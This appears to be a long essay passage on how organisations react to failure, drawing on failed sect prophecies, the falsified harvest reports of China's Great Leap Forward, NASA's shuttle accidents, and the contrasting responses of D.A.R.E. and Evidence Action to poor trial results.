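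A quick explanation may also help. Followers of Joanna Southcott, an English prophet, expected her to give birth to a holy child in 1814. When she died without doing so, George Turner said the child had gone straight from the womb to heaven, and most of her followers stayed. He then predicted that the child would return in 1820, and lost credibility when it did not. In Missoula, by contrast, members spent several days in separate shelters with little information. But a quick explanation is not enough, because Martin had hers within hours and her group still broke up.

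The company of other believers, which Festinger and his colleagues emphasised, probably helps people keep their beliefs after a prediction fails. But members of the Universal Link, which expected a cosmic revelation by Christmas 1967, had little such company. They were scattered across Europe and the United States, and according to Melton they still came to believe that the revelation had occurred on a spiritual level.

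Kelly thinks that groups fare better after a failed prediction if they based it on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, rather than on a leader's private revelations. When an interpreter of the Bible gets a date wrong, someone else can reinterpret the text, but a medium's mistake gives her followers reason to doubt everything else she has told them. Chase used this distinction when he said that he and Jensen were not prophets and only interpreted scripture. The idea is plausible, but many cases are hard to classify. Jensen also claimed to be a figure foretold in the Bible, and Southcott relied on both visions and scripture.

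### From sects to organisations with staff

These cases support a weaker version of the third premise than Festinger's. Committed people often try to explain failure, and leaders who have staked their reputation on a prediction seem especially keen to do so. But failure did not generally make members more active, and in Missoula it made them much less active. This suggests looking at what members of other organisations do, as well as what their leaders announce. For example, if a charity's staff have quietly stopped using a method, the charity may have learned more than its annual report shows.

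The comparison with sects is limited because a failed doomsday prediction is far clearer than most evidence about a mission, which gives a charity or political party more room to explain away poor results. Sect members who lose faith can also stop turning up, while employees may stay because they need the salary. An organisation with a payroll could therefore survive for many years after its staff stop believing in its mission, as long as it has funding.

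Jensen's sect eventually took up administrative work. In 1991 he set up a twelve-person council to prepare for world government after the apocalypse. Although the sect probably had fewer than a hundred members, it acquired elected officers, city and county councils and formal rules of procedure, and the national council's meetings grew longer and more frequent. Former council members told Balch and colleagues that the death of Jensen's wife had made him think about who would carry on his work, and suggested that the new offices kept people motivated as the predictions lost influence. Most organisations with staff have administrative work from the start, so their people can stay busy without asking whether the mission is making progress.

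## When bad news does not reach the people who decide

Decision-makers can discount a bad result only if it reaches them. Suppose the vaccination charity's directors have dismissed a clinic manager for reporting that coverage was falling. The remaining managers may then report every good trial and withhold the bad ones. Even if the directors read those reports without bias, they would become as confident that useless text reminders work as directors who had seen every trial and ignored the failures. Weighing the evidence better would help directors who ignore failures, but these directors first need to obtain the missing results.

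The two problems are connected, because how leaders treat bad news affects whether they hear any later. China's Great Leap Forward, a campaign that began in 1958 to industrialise rapidly and bring communism closer, is an extreme example. It led to a famine, and *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates that between 16.5 and 45 million people died. The American space agency NASA, which lost two space shuttles and their crews, is a different case. Its engineers recorded the faults accurately, but over time the faults stopped counting as bad news.

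### A harvest that existed on paper

In November 1957 Mao Zedong declared that China would overtake Britain within fifteen years. Senior colleagues who had argued for a slower pace, including the premier, Zhou Enlai, had to confess their mistakes, and several cautious provincial leaders lost their posts. In *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) argue that officials learned from this to report what Mao hoped to hear.

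Chinese communes soon began competing to announce record yields. On 8 June 1958 a commune in Henan claimed a wheat harvest equal to about 1.5 kilograms per square metre. By late September the record was 6.4 kilograms. Denmark, then the world leader in wheat yields, averaged less than 0.4 kilograms. The record for rice, claimed in Guangdong, was about 45 kilograms per square metre.

All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues give figures exaggerated their 1958 output. Jilin exaggerated least, by 13%, while Shandong reported four times its real harvest. Together the 22 provinces reported about 417 million tons but produced about 186 million.

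The leaders in Beijing knew that some of this was invented, but they discounted it by far too little. In November 1958 the vice-premier for agriculture, Tan Zhenlin, estimated the national harvest at 425 million tons after allowing for exaggeration, and guaranteed at least 375 million. The true figure was about 200 million.

The table compares the harvests announced at the time, as recorded in *Communes and the Agricultural Crisis in Communist China* (Jones and Poleman, 1962), with later estimates. The later figures for 1959 and 1960 apply the falls of 15% and 16% reported in *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001).

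| Year | Announced harvest (million tons) | Later estimate (million tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 375, later cut to 250 | 200 |
| 1959 | 270 | 170 |
| 1960 | None | 143 |

Accurate figures may have existed all along. Xue Muqiao, who ran the national statistics bureau, later wrote that he had advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders, but to keep the real numbers in case Beijing asked for them.

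### From false reports to empty granaries

The state was the only legal buyer of grain. Under a system known as procurement, it took a quota from the countryside each year to feed the cities, pay for imported machinery and supply provinces that were short of grain. From 1955 to 1957 it based the quotas on past yields. In 1958 it began to base them on the harvest it expected, so exaggerated reports could lead directly to larger quotas.

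The leaders also worried about what to do with so much grain. Mao proposed resting some of the land, and in 1959 the area sown with grain fell by about 10%. Net exports reached a record 4.16 million tons that year. Meng and colleagues estimate that rural people needed an average of 1,871 calories a day for hard work and healthy growth. At that rate, the exported grain could have fed about 22 million people for a year.

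False reports thus helped to make the harvests worse as well as hiding how bad they were. An and colleagues estimate that excessive procurement caused about 52% of the fall in grain output, mainly because hungry peasants could not work as hard on the next crop. Moving workers and other resources out of farming caused another 29%, and the weather 16%. (Their estimates add up to more than 100% because greater use of modern inputs, such as fertiliser, offset part of the fall.)

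### The letter at Lushan

Some bad news did get through during the first year. An official summary in April 1958 described serious food shortages in 16 provinces and regions. That October Mao expressed concern about 40,000 deaths from starvation in Yunnan, and the following spring he expressed concern that 25 million people were at risk. These examples come from *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962* (Bernstein, 2013), a review of a collection of archival documents.

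In July 1959 the party's leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a private letter criticising the campaign's excesses and the false reports of high yields. The letter did not mention famine, according to Fan and colleagues, although Meng and colleagues describe Peng as the only senior leader known to have warned that famine was possible. Mao circulated the letter among the top leaders, and Peng lost his posts. Time's *No Dissent*, a first-person account, describes how its writer had expected the meeting to correct the radical policies and saw the opposite happen.

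A new campaign against "rightists" followed. By 1961 the party had labelled 3.65 million officials as rightists, and it then admitted that 70% of the labels were wrong. Investigators later found six cases of local authorities intercepting letters to Mao or other senior leaders. In one Sichuan county, villagers walked to other counties to post their complaints.

The leaders had some reason to doubt reports of shortages, because local officials had often understated harvests to keep grain for their villages or themselves. But after Lushan the authorities treated missing grain as proof that somebody was hiding it, and tortured officials and villagers to find it. So hardly anything a village could report would have counted as evidence of a poor harvest. In the 1959–60 season the state took almost 40% of the crop and kept 28% after returning some to the villages.

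### Did Mao know?

Fan and colleagues tried to infer what each level of government knew from how it moved grain. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, while provincial leaders decided how much went back to the villages. In 1959 and 1960, provincial leaders returned more grain where the famine was worse. Beijing tended to take more from the worst-hit provinces in 1959 and did not start taking less from them until 1961. It had reduced its demands after floods in 1954 and 1956, so it could respond when it had the information. Fan and colleagues conclude that the provinces knew about the famine and Beijing largely did not.

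But China's leaders would have behaved in the same way if they had heard about the famine and refused to act. Fan and colleagues reply that Mao could not have accepted the deaths of millions of peasants, his main supporters. Bernstein (2006), in *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960*, concludes instead that Mao wilfully ignored what he had learned. In late 1958 Mao had condemned deadly overwork and hunger, and had recognised that political pressure on officials was a major cause, but after Lushan he revived both the policies and the pressure.

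The two accounts are fairly consistent if they describe different periods. Mao had a good deal of information until the summer of 1959 but gave it too little weight. He then punished Peng, which ensured that he would receive much less, so any later ignorance was largely his own doing.

### Ambitious officials or a rigid system?

Some provinces suffered far more than others, which commitment at the top does not explain. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) attributed part of the difference to officials' careers rather than ideology. They compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces run by alternate members, who ranked just below them and had much to gain from promotion. Under alternate members, excess procurement was about 3% higher and the excess death rate was about 1.1 per 1,000 people higher. They calculated that rank alone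 could explain about 17% of the excess deaths.

This result is now hard to rely on because the American Political Science Review's editors warned in 2023 that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, compared officials close to the dividing line between the two ranks and found a gap in procurement three times as large as the overall one. That supports the idea, but Kung was also one of the two researchers who wrote the original article.

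Meng and colleagues put more weight on the procurement system itself. They calculate that even after procurement, the countryside had almost three times the food needed to keep everyone alive, so the famine must have depended on how the food was distributed. They also find that death rates were higher in the provinces that normally produced more food per person, the opposite of what one would expect.

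Their explanation is that the state set quotas in advance and could not change them quickly after a bad harvest. In their example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of food, and the state always takes the same amount from each region.

| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Harvest after a 20% fall | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | −106 | −29 | +134 |
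| Food left after the fall | 94 | 107 | 134 |

Region A grows the most food but is the only region to go hungry. If the state divided the smaller harvest equally, each region would have 112 tons. Meng and colleagues roughly estimate that this rigidity accounts for 32% to 43% of famine deaths. Their measures of political zeal explained very little, and more productive provinces were, if anything, less zealous.

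The two studies disagree less than this suggests. Kung and Chen studied officials' rank, which is not part of Meng and colleagues' index of zeal, and Meng and colleagues regard the explanations as complementary. Meng and colleagues disagree more sharply with Fan and colleagues about why quotas did not fall. Meng and colleagues say that Beijing often needed more than a year to establish the size of a harvest, and that even its relief in 1954 did not match the losses. Fan and colleagues think the system was flexible enough until false reports misled Beijing. Either way, fixed quotas become much more dangerous when nobody dares to report that they are too high.

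### What ended the campaign

In October 1960 Mao received a report on Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where about 1.05 million people, 14% of the population, had died from hunger and violence. Local leaders had tried to hide the deaths and stop refugees from leaving. The report shocked him, and he sent senior colleagues to investigate other regions. He also asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw, which suggests he no longer trusted the official reports.

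Liu Shaoqi, the party's second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home province of Hunan in early 1961 and learned how inflated the reported yields had been. The government had already begun a partial retreat in the summer of 1960, according to Meng and colleagues. It now cut procurement, sent workers back to the farms and switched from exporting grain to importing it, buying 5.8 million tons in 1961. Mao blamed lower-level officials, but he faced unprecedented criticism within the party in 1962 and lost influence for some years.

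Mao changed course after people outside the usual chain of reporting gave him information, but by then most of the deaths had already occurred. Fan and colleagues estimate that more than 14 million people had died by the end of 1960.

### How a known fault became normal at NASA

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because of a fault that engineers had first seen more than four years earlier. This happened even though NASA's engineers were free to record faults and its managers held formal reviews before each launch.

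The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings sealing each joint. Hot gas was not supposed to reach these rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it eroded one. Engineers investigated, calculated that a ring could survive more damage than this, and noted that a second ring sat behind it. They judged the risk acceptable, and NASA kept flying. When later flights came back with more damage, engineers did the same, and each successful flight made the damage seem more tolerable.

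The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a process she called the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People accept a small departure from the original standard, nothing terrible happens, and they then judge the next departure against the new standard. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or hiding anything. Vaughan found that the engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures for accepting risks.

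Successful flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If the fault would destroy one flight in 25, the shuttle would still have had about a 38% chance (0.96^24) of completing the 24 safe flights it made before Challenger. If the fault would destroy only one flight in 100, the chance would have been 79%. The safe flights were therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk, while the damaged rings were direct evidence that the joint did not work as designed. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, similarly argued that because the rings were not designed to erode, erosion was a sign that something was wrong and could not be used to measure how safe they were.

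The night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch was unusually cold, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that the rings in the booster joints would be too stiff to seal. They advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. Their evidence looked weak because they concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which included one of the warmest flights. The commission that investigated the accident also included the undamaged flights. It found damaged rings on all four launches with joints at 63°F or colder, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or warmer. These data had been available before the launch, but nobody had made this comparison.

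NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. The senior officials who made the final decision to launch never learned that the engineers had objected.

### Columbia and the lessons that lapsed

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank had hit the left wing shortly after launch and made a hole that let in hot gas.

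The space shuttle's original design did not allow its fuel tank to shed debris that could hit the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in 2003, found that foam had come off the tank on 65 of the 79 flights with usable pictures. On at least six flights before Columbia's last, it had come off the same part of the tank as it did on that flight. Repairing small dents became routine, and managers came to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece hit a booster, but NASA did not treat this as a reason to stop flying, and Columbia launched for the last time two flights later.

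Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day and tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. The board observed that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove it was safe. Challenger's engineers had faced the same reversal.

After the Challenger accident, the presidential commission called for a safety organisation independent of the shuttle programme. The board that investigated the Columbia accident found that in 2003 the safety staff still depended on the programme for much of their funding, and that they had said little during Columbia's flight. It concluded that NASA had not corrected the organisational causes of the Challenger accident.

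### Was the mission to blame?

Devotion to a mission is a doubtful explanation for either the Challenger or the Columbia accident. NASA was under pressure to keep to a schedule. Before Challenger, it planned to increase its launches to 24 a year, but it managed only nine in 1985. Before Columbia, managers were trying to finish a major stage of the International Space Station by February 2004. Engineers also have to accept some imperfections or nothing would fly, and most judgements that look reckless now seemed reasonable to competent people at the time.

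This objection is largely right. Madsen found that commercial airlines had slightly more accidents when they were close to their profit targets, and ideology is an unlikely explanation for that. The Thiokol engineers who opposed the launch presumably cared as much about spaceflight as the managers who approved it. Normalisation requires only a fault that rarely causes disaster and some disadvantage to stopping, and both are common in ordinary businesses.

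The mission may still have contributed, because NASA had promised the country routine access to space and a long delay would have cast doubt on that promise. But the shuttle accidents are poor evidence that mission-driven organisations hear less bad news than others. The Great Leap is better evidence that commitment at the top can keep bad news from leaders. Officials lied about harvests because Mao rewarded belief in the campaign and punished doubt. Even there, his power over their careers may have mattered more than the strength of his convictions, since a dictator who cared only about money could also frighten people into lying.

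### How the information got through

Premise 4 of the pessimistic argument is that nothing outside the organisation forces a correction in time. In China, hardly anything outside the state could have forced one. The government controlled the press and had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage. Correction had to wait until Mao himself asked for information.

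NASA could not hide the loss of a shuttle. It grounded the fleet for more than two years after each of the two accidents, and investigators from outside the shuttle programme questioned its staff and published what they found. The investigators could also settle technical arguments by running tests. Some managers doubted that light foam could badly damage a wing until July 2003, when investigators fired a piece at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches (40 centimetres) across.

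Outsiders therefore did force NASA to correct itself, but only after people had died, and the first correction did not last. The outside safety panel that Congress set up for NASA in 1968 prevented neither accident. Premise 4 is too strong if it means that outsiders have no effect, but its last two words hold in both cases. Outside scrutiny is most likely to come in time if it does not rely on the organisation's own account of its results. A donor who doubts the vaccination charity's figures would learn more by surveying a few villages than by asking the directors for another report.

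## Two programmes that did badly in trials

The leaders of D.A.R.E. and Evidence Action did learn of their programmes' poor results. D.A.R.E. (Drug Abuse Resistance Education) sends police officers into American schools to teach children to refuse drugs. Evidence Action, a charity, ran No Lean Season, which lent money to poor farm workers in Bangladesh so they could travel to find work. Researchers ran good trials and found that neither programme was achieving its purpose, so both organisations faced a method shortfall. D.A.R.E. has changed its lessons several times but still relies on the police to teach them. Evidence Action closed No Lean Season about a year after the first disappointing results.

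### The evidence on D.A.R.E.

D.A.R.E. began in Los Angeles in 1983 and spread before anyone had tested it properly. Its lessons came from an early version of a University of Southern California programme called SMART. *Truth or Dare?* (Hunt-Stone, 2024) reports that SMART's developers later tested about 30 versions and found that it did not work. A 1986 study for the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, was more favourable to D.A.R.E. The department then gave D.A.R.E. $140,000 to go nationwide, according to Youth Today's *A DAREing Rescue* (2001), and by 1992 Congress was setting aside $10 million for it.

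The institute later paid for a much more thorough review, led by the Research Triangle Institute. In *Past and Future Directions of the D.A.R.E. Program*, Ringwalt, Greene and colleagues (1994) found 18 evaluations of the core course, which had 17 weekly lessons for children in the fifth or sixth grade (aged about 10 to 12). They kept the eight that had a comparison group and allowed for differences that existed before the lessons. William DeJong's study, which had helped D.A.R.E. to expand, does not seem to have met this standard, since his name appears in the list of 18 but not among the eight.

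Ringwalt and colleagues used effect sizes to compare D.A.R.E. with 25 other programmes for children of the same age. Some of these were traditional, with a teacher doing most of the talking, and others were interactive, with pupils working in small groups and practising refusing drugs. An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which puts results from different questionnaires on the same scale.

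| Outcome just after the course | D.A.R.E. | Traditional programmes | Interactive programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about drugs | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Social skills | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Attitude to police | 0.13 | – | – |
| Attitudes to drugs | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Self-esteem | 0.06 | – | – |
| Drug use (positive = less use) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

An effect of 0.42 would lift an average pupil to about the 66th percentile for knowledge, while an effect of 0.06 would do so only to about the 52nd. The effect on drug use was too small to distinguish from zero. When Ringwalt and colleagues looked at each drug separately, they found a small but significant effect on smoking and practically none on marijuana.

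They also gave reasons for caution. Few children of that age use drugs, so there was little for the lessons to prevent. Many pupils in the comparison groups had probably received some other drug education. The interactive programmes were mostly small and run by researchers, and a programme often does worse once thousands of ordinary instructors deliver it. In 1994, a supporter of D.A.R.E. could reasonably have waited for longer trials.

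Longer trials also had poor results. *The effectiveness of Drug Abuse Resistance Education (project DARE)*, a five-year randomised trial, found that the course had limited effects on drug use and that its effects generally tended to fade. In 1998 Dennis Rosenbaum of the University of Illinois at Chicago reported on a six-year study of 1,798 pupils, which Berman and Fox (2009) describe in *The Complicated Relationship between Research and Practice*. The gains in knowledge, attitudes to police and confidence in refusing drugs wore off within a year or two, and drug use was 3 to 5 percentage points higher among suburban pupils who had taken D.A.R.E. The suburban result got most of the publicity, but it concerns only one group of pupils and could be due to chance. The lack of any lasting benefit is better established. In 2003 Congress's auditors reviewed six long-term evaluations, none of which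 had found a significant difference in illicit drug use.

### How D.A.R.E. replied

D.A.R.E. America, the nonprofit that runs the programme, publicly criticised the Research Triangle Institute's preliminary findings when they came out in 1993. One of its regional directors said that its head, Glenn Levant, was openly contemptuous of most of the researchers, and thought he took the criticism personally because D.A.R.E. "was his baby". Rosenbaum, who was one of D.A.R.E. America's critics, says that it used lawyers to sue or threaten them. Hunt-Stone reports that supporters also accused critics of siding with drug cartels or of wanting to sell rival programmes.

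D.A.R.E.'s one good answer was that the review covered a course it was about to replace. In 1993 it set up a scientific advisory board and piloted a revised course with more participation, which it planned to train all its officers to teach from September 1994. But a revised course needs its own trial, and when D.A.R.E. eventually agreed to a large trial, it was of a different curriculum.

Meanwhile, many school districts still wanted D.A.R.E. Ringwalt and colleagues also surveyed districts and found that 52% used it in at least one school. Of these, over 40% planned to expand it, and 21% of the districts without it wanted to start. A drug prevention coordinator at a school without D.A.R.E. admitted that she did not really know what it was, but said, "I assume that because it is in other schools, it is good."

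### Why schools and police kept it

Carol Weiss, a Harvard professor who studied how governments use research, first assumed that schools kept D.A.R.E. because they had not heard about the evidence. In 2001 her team began visiting 16 school districts in four states where researchers had carried out large evaluations. Eight of the districts were using D.A.R.E.

Nearly all the officials knew about the negative findings, though few had read the research. Six districts had dropped D.A.R.E. within the previous few years, each partly because of the findings. In one, a health coordinator's husband had saved her a critical magazine article. In another, newspaper stories confirmed what the city manager and a police lieutenant already believed. The districts that kept D.A.R.E. had heard much the same news. *Good reasons for ignoring good evaluation* (Birkeland, Murphy-Graham and Weiss, 2005) sets out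 these districts' reasons for keeping the programme, and Berman and Fox describe three of them.

Some officials said that nobody should expect D.A.R.E. to reduce drug use by itself, and a school board member in Massachusetts called that expectation "silly". She was probably right, but the trials compared pupils who had D.A.R.E. with similar pupils who did not, so they should have detected even a modest contribution from the lessons alongside parents, friends and other influences.

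Other officials valued D.A.R.E. for the relationships it built between the police, pupils and schools. One police chief said he could get anything he needed from the schools by picking up the phone. In Colorado, D.A.R.E. officers helped reassure pupils that it was safe to return to school after the shootings at nearby Columbine. This is the soundest of the three reasons. The trials found a small effect on pupils' attitudes to the police, which faded, but Ringwalt and colleagues acknowledged that no study had examined the relationships themselves or the effects on the officers. However, a police force could probably build these relationships without teaching 17 lessons on drugs. A district that keeps D.A.R.E. for this reason has also replaced the programme's goal, and should say so to parents who think the lessons prevent drug abuse.

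Many officials also believed that their own version of D.A.R.E. was better than most. Berman and Fox point out that a programme that fails on average can still work in some places. But none of the eight evaluations in the 1994 review found an effect size above 0.11 for drug use, and D.A.R.E. took pride in teaching the same lessons everywhere. Without local evidence, these officials had little reason to think their programmes were exceptions.

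Weiss described the districts' reasoning as a mixture of "rationality and rationalization". That seems fair, although her sample may overstate how well informed schools were. She chose states with large evaluations partly because officials there were more likely to have heard of the findings.

### New lessons, same officers

For years the federal government paid for D.A.R.E. regardless of what the trials found. In 1994, the year of the review, Congress named it in a law on how state governors should spend grants for drug education. But in 1998 a House subcommittee called on D.A.R.E. America to revise its curriculum, and the regional director remembered congressmen meeting him at the door with printouts of the studies. From 1 July that year, the Department of Education's *Safe and Drug-Free Schools Program* (1998) applied new "Principles of Effectiveness" to the grants. These favoured programmes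 supported by research, and in 2000 D.A.R.E. failed to qualify.

Hunt-Stone thinks that losing funds did more than scientific criticism to make D.A.R.E. change. The order of events suggests that the threat of losing them was enough, because D.A.R.E. had already asked federal officials to arrange a meeting with its critics in May 1998. The two causes are hard to separate, since the research had turned congressmen against the programme.

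After that meeting, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, committed $14 million over five years to a new curriculum and a trial of it. It gave the money to Zili Sloboda, a researcher at the University of Akron, rather than to D.A.R.E. Her curriculum, *Take Charge of Your Life*, had ten lessons in seventh grade and seven in ninth grade. Police officers still taught it, but it had more discussion and role-play than the previous one.

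The first results, in late 2002, showed that pupils had slightly better attitudes and were slightly better at refusing drugs. The final results were worse. According to *Taking Charge of Your Life*, a profile on CrimeSolutions, a US government website that rates such programmes, Sloboda's team randomly assigned 83 groups of schools in six cities and analysed data on 17,320 pupils. By eleventh grade, those who had taken the course reported significantly more drinking, binge drinking and smoking than the others. There was no difference in marijuana use.

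Hurricane Katrina had disrupted the trial by sending many pupils from New Orleans to Houston, and most pupils in the comparison schools received other drug education. These problems could have hidden a benefit, but they do not explain why the D.A.R.E. pupils drank more. The encouraging early results also show the risk of relying on proxies, since a charity that stopped measuring after the first year would have reported a success.

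D.A.R.E. America's later account of the trial was more favourable than the results. In 2017 its president, Frank Pegueros, told ADAW, a newsletter on addiction policy, that pupils had shown "positive outcomes for four years", which then faded until none remained by the seventh year. He also said it was nearly impossible to show benefits among elementary school children because so few use drugs. This is a reasonable objection to the trials of the original course, but Sloboda's pupils were older, and her team followed them for five years.

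D.A.R.E. gave up Sloboda's curriculum. It began looking for a replacement in 2007, two years before the final results were published, and considered nine programmes from a federal register of evidence-based programmes. Pegueros rejected eight because of how they trained their instructors. He chose *keepin' it REAL*, which teaches children to refuse, explain, avoid or leave when offered drugs. D.A.R.E. introduced it in middle schools in 2010 and in elementary schools in 2012–13.

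The evidence for keepin' it REAL came mostly from classes that ordinary teachers taught in middle schools. *Fidelity of D.A.R.E. Officers' Delivery of "keepin' it REAL"* notes that in an earlier trial, students taught a fifth-grade version did no better than the comparison group. D.A.R.E. worked with the developers on its own fifth-grade version and commissioned an evaluation in 2018. Hansen, Beamon and colleagues (2023), in *D.A.R.E./keepin' it REAL elementary curriculum*, concluded that this version reduced drinking, drunkenness and vaping.

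This is much weaker evidence than Sloboda's trial, because the study had no comparison group of real children. Hansen and colleagues instead used data from 25 earlier studies to predict how each pupil would have behaved without the lessons. They also had usable answers a year later from only 24% of the 6,122 pupils who started, largely because of the pandemic. The missing pupils may have been the ones most likely to drink. Those who remained had spent much of the year at home, with fewer chances to drink with friends than pupils in the earlier studies would have had.

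D.A.R.E. presents the result with more confidence. Its leaflet *Keepin it Real* calls the curriculum "Evidence-based, Successful and Effective" and lists a significant reduction in smoking, although Hansen and colleagues could not estimate that effect because too few pupils smoked. Police in Brazil teach a translated version of the curriculum. According to *Implementation fidelity of a Brazilian drug use prevention program*, a recent study there found no benefit over comparison groups in either fifth or seventh grade, and the seventh-grade course seemed to make pupils more likely to accept marijuana.

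D.A.R.E. has learned something, since it stopped lecturing, submitted one curriculum to a demanding trial and dropped it. But it has kept its police officers throughout, and none of the large trials compared officers with teachers giving the same lessons. D.A.R.E. has repeatedly tested and replaced its lessons, which were the part of its method it could most easily give up.

### No Lean Season

In rural Bangladesh, many farm workers and their families go hungry in the lean season, the months between planting and harvest when there is little work. Some could find jobs in a town but cannot afford the journey. No Lean Season offered them an interest-free loan of about $20 on condition that they went.

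The idea had done well in trials before Evidence Action tried it on a large scale. In a 2008 experiment, households that received a small grant or loan were much more likely to send someone away to work, and they ate more. Migration, income and consumption rose in a 2014 trial. A 2013 trial did not increase migration, perhaps because political violence and strikes made travel riskier that year. In November 2017 GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities to donors, named No Lean Season one of its nine top charities. It estimated that the programme did about five times as much good per dollar as giving people cash.

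By then, Evidence Action had begun a much larger trial. In 2017 it offered loans to 158,155 households, nearly ten times as many as the year before, and 77% of households were eligible, up from 49%. GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* reports that the researchers found no evidence that the programme changed how many people migrated, and no significant effect on income or consumption.

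The researchers considered three kinds of explanation:

- The staff who offered the loans had targets to meet, so they may have approached people who were likely to migrate anyway.
- Severe flooding may have made 2017 an unusually bad year.
- The programme may not work at scale, for example because a large number of migrants compete for the same jobs.

They thought the first was the most likely. This explanation was convenient because it suggested that the idea was sound and only the delivery had gone wrong. Evidence Action checked it by surveying the staff about how they had chosen borrowers, changing their instructions and starting another large trial in the 2018 season. In November 2018 it stopped raising money for the programme until the results came in, and agreed with GiveWell that No Lean Season should no longer be a top charity.

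GiveWell also published its revised estimate. It had expected the programme to achieve 80% of the migration seen in the most successful part of the 2014 trial, and now expected 40%, which halved the estimated good per dollar. Someone would expect 40% if they thought the programme was equally likely to work as well as GiveWell had assumed or to do nothing. As with the text reminders, one null result was a reason to be less confident in the programme, but not to be certain that it was useless.

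### Why Evidence Action closed it

In February 2019, Evidence Action heard allegations that its local partner had improperly obtained government approval for the programme and that an official had asked for a bribe. It ended the partnership and hired lawyers to investigate. The lawyers could not confirm that anyone had paid a bribe, and said that the partner had not cooperated fully.

The partner had largely run the programme. Evidence Action's *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* estimates that finding a new partner and rebuilding might have taken one to two years. The charity decided that its money and its managers' time would do more good elsewhere, and announced the closure in mid-2019. The programme had more than two years' funding left in late 2018, so it had not run out of money. In January 2019 an accident at a brick kiln had killed 13 people, five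 of them from households in the programme, but Evidence Action and GiveWell say this did not influence the decision.

The null result was therefore only one cause of the closure. When Evidence Action closed the programme, researchers were still collecting data for the second trial. GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season* reports that the break with the partner "tipped the balance". If the partner had stayed, Evidence Action would probably have waited for the second trial's results. If the 2017 trial had gone well, the charity might have thought the programme worth rebuilding. The halt to fundraising is better evidence than the closure that the charity responds to trials, because the halt came before the trouble with the partner.

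Evidence Action paid for researchers to finish the second trial so that others could learn from it. It did not claim that the idea had failed, and still says in *Exited Programs* that it is unclear whether migration subsidies are a cost-effective way to reduce seasonal poverty.

### Was D.A.R.E. a case of escalation?

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one chose it or has already invested in it. Barry Staw demonstrated it in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Business students played executives deciding which of two divisions of a company should receive research money. They then learned how the division had performed and divided a further $20 million between the two. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that division about $13 million, while students who took over after someone else's equally bad choice gave it about $9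 million. The division's prospects were the same in both cases, so the extra $4 million presumably came from a wish to prove the first decision right.

Levant's reaction in the 1990s looks much like this. But escalation is hard to prove outside a laboratory, because we rarely see what someone with no stake in the original decision would have done. Pegueros did not launch D.A.R.E., yet he also kept the police in the classroom. So did many of the school officials Weiss's team interviewed, who had less reputation at stake than Levant. Personal responsibility can therefore explain only part of what happened, and D.A.R.E. differed from Evidence Action in at least four other ways.

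D.A.R.E. America existed to run D.A.R.E., and its name, training centres and support from police chiefs all depended on having officers in classrooms. Giving that up would have meant becoming a different organisation. No Lean Season, by contrast, was one project in a part of Evidence Action that existed to test new programmes. Evidence Action has also dropped a nutrition campaign in Kenya after an inconclusive evaluation, and helped decide against expanding an HIV education course in Botswana after ambiguous results.

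Evidence Action also had another programme to work on, a deworming programme that GiveWell recommended, and much of the unspent money for No Lean Season eventually went to it. In the earlier example, the evening clinic similarly made it easier for managers to give up the text reminders. Schools could choose other drug education, some of it with better evidence, but D.A.R.E. America had no second programme to fall back on.

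Their funders wanted different things. Until 1998 D.A.R.E. could keep its federal support without showing that it reduced drug use, so admitting failure would only have hurt it. GiveWell chose charities based on their evidence, and wrote that Evidence Action's openness about the 2017 trial had increased its confidence in the charity. Evidence Action gained no extra money from the closure, because GiveWell planned to reduce its next recommended grant for deworming by the amount transferred. But it could report a bad result without losing its main supporters.

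Finally, Evidence Action had agreed to the 2017 trial in advance and had designed the programme around a series of such tests, whereas outsiders tested the original D.A.R.E. after it had spread across the country. When D.A.R.E. did agree to a trial in advance, it behaved more like Evidence Action and gave up the curriculum, though it later misdescribed the result. The comparison is useful because the organisation and its mission were the same both times. By then, however, D.A.R.E. was also under pressure from Congress and the Department of Education, so the agreement may not explain the change.

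These four differences are plausible causes, but two cases cannot establish which of them mattered. The organisations also differ in size, age, country and political support, and any of these could explain the contrast. The cases are well known because one programme continued despite poor results and a charity admitted that the other had failed. A fair test would need many organisations, chosen before anyone knew how they would respond.

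### What American cities did with their own trials

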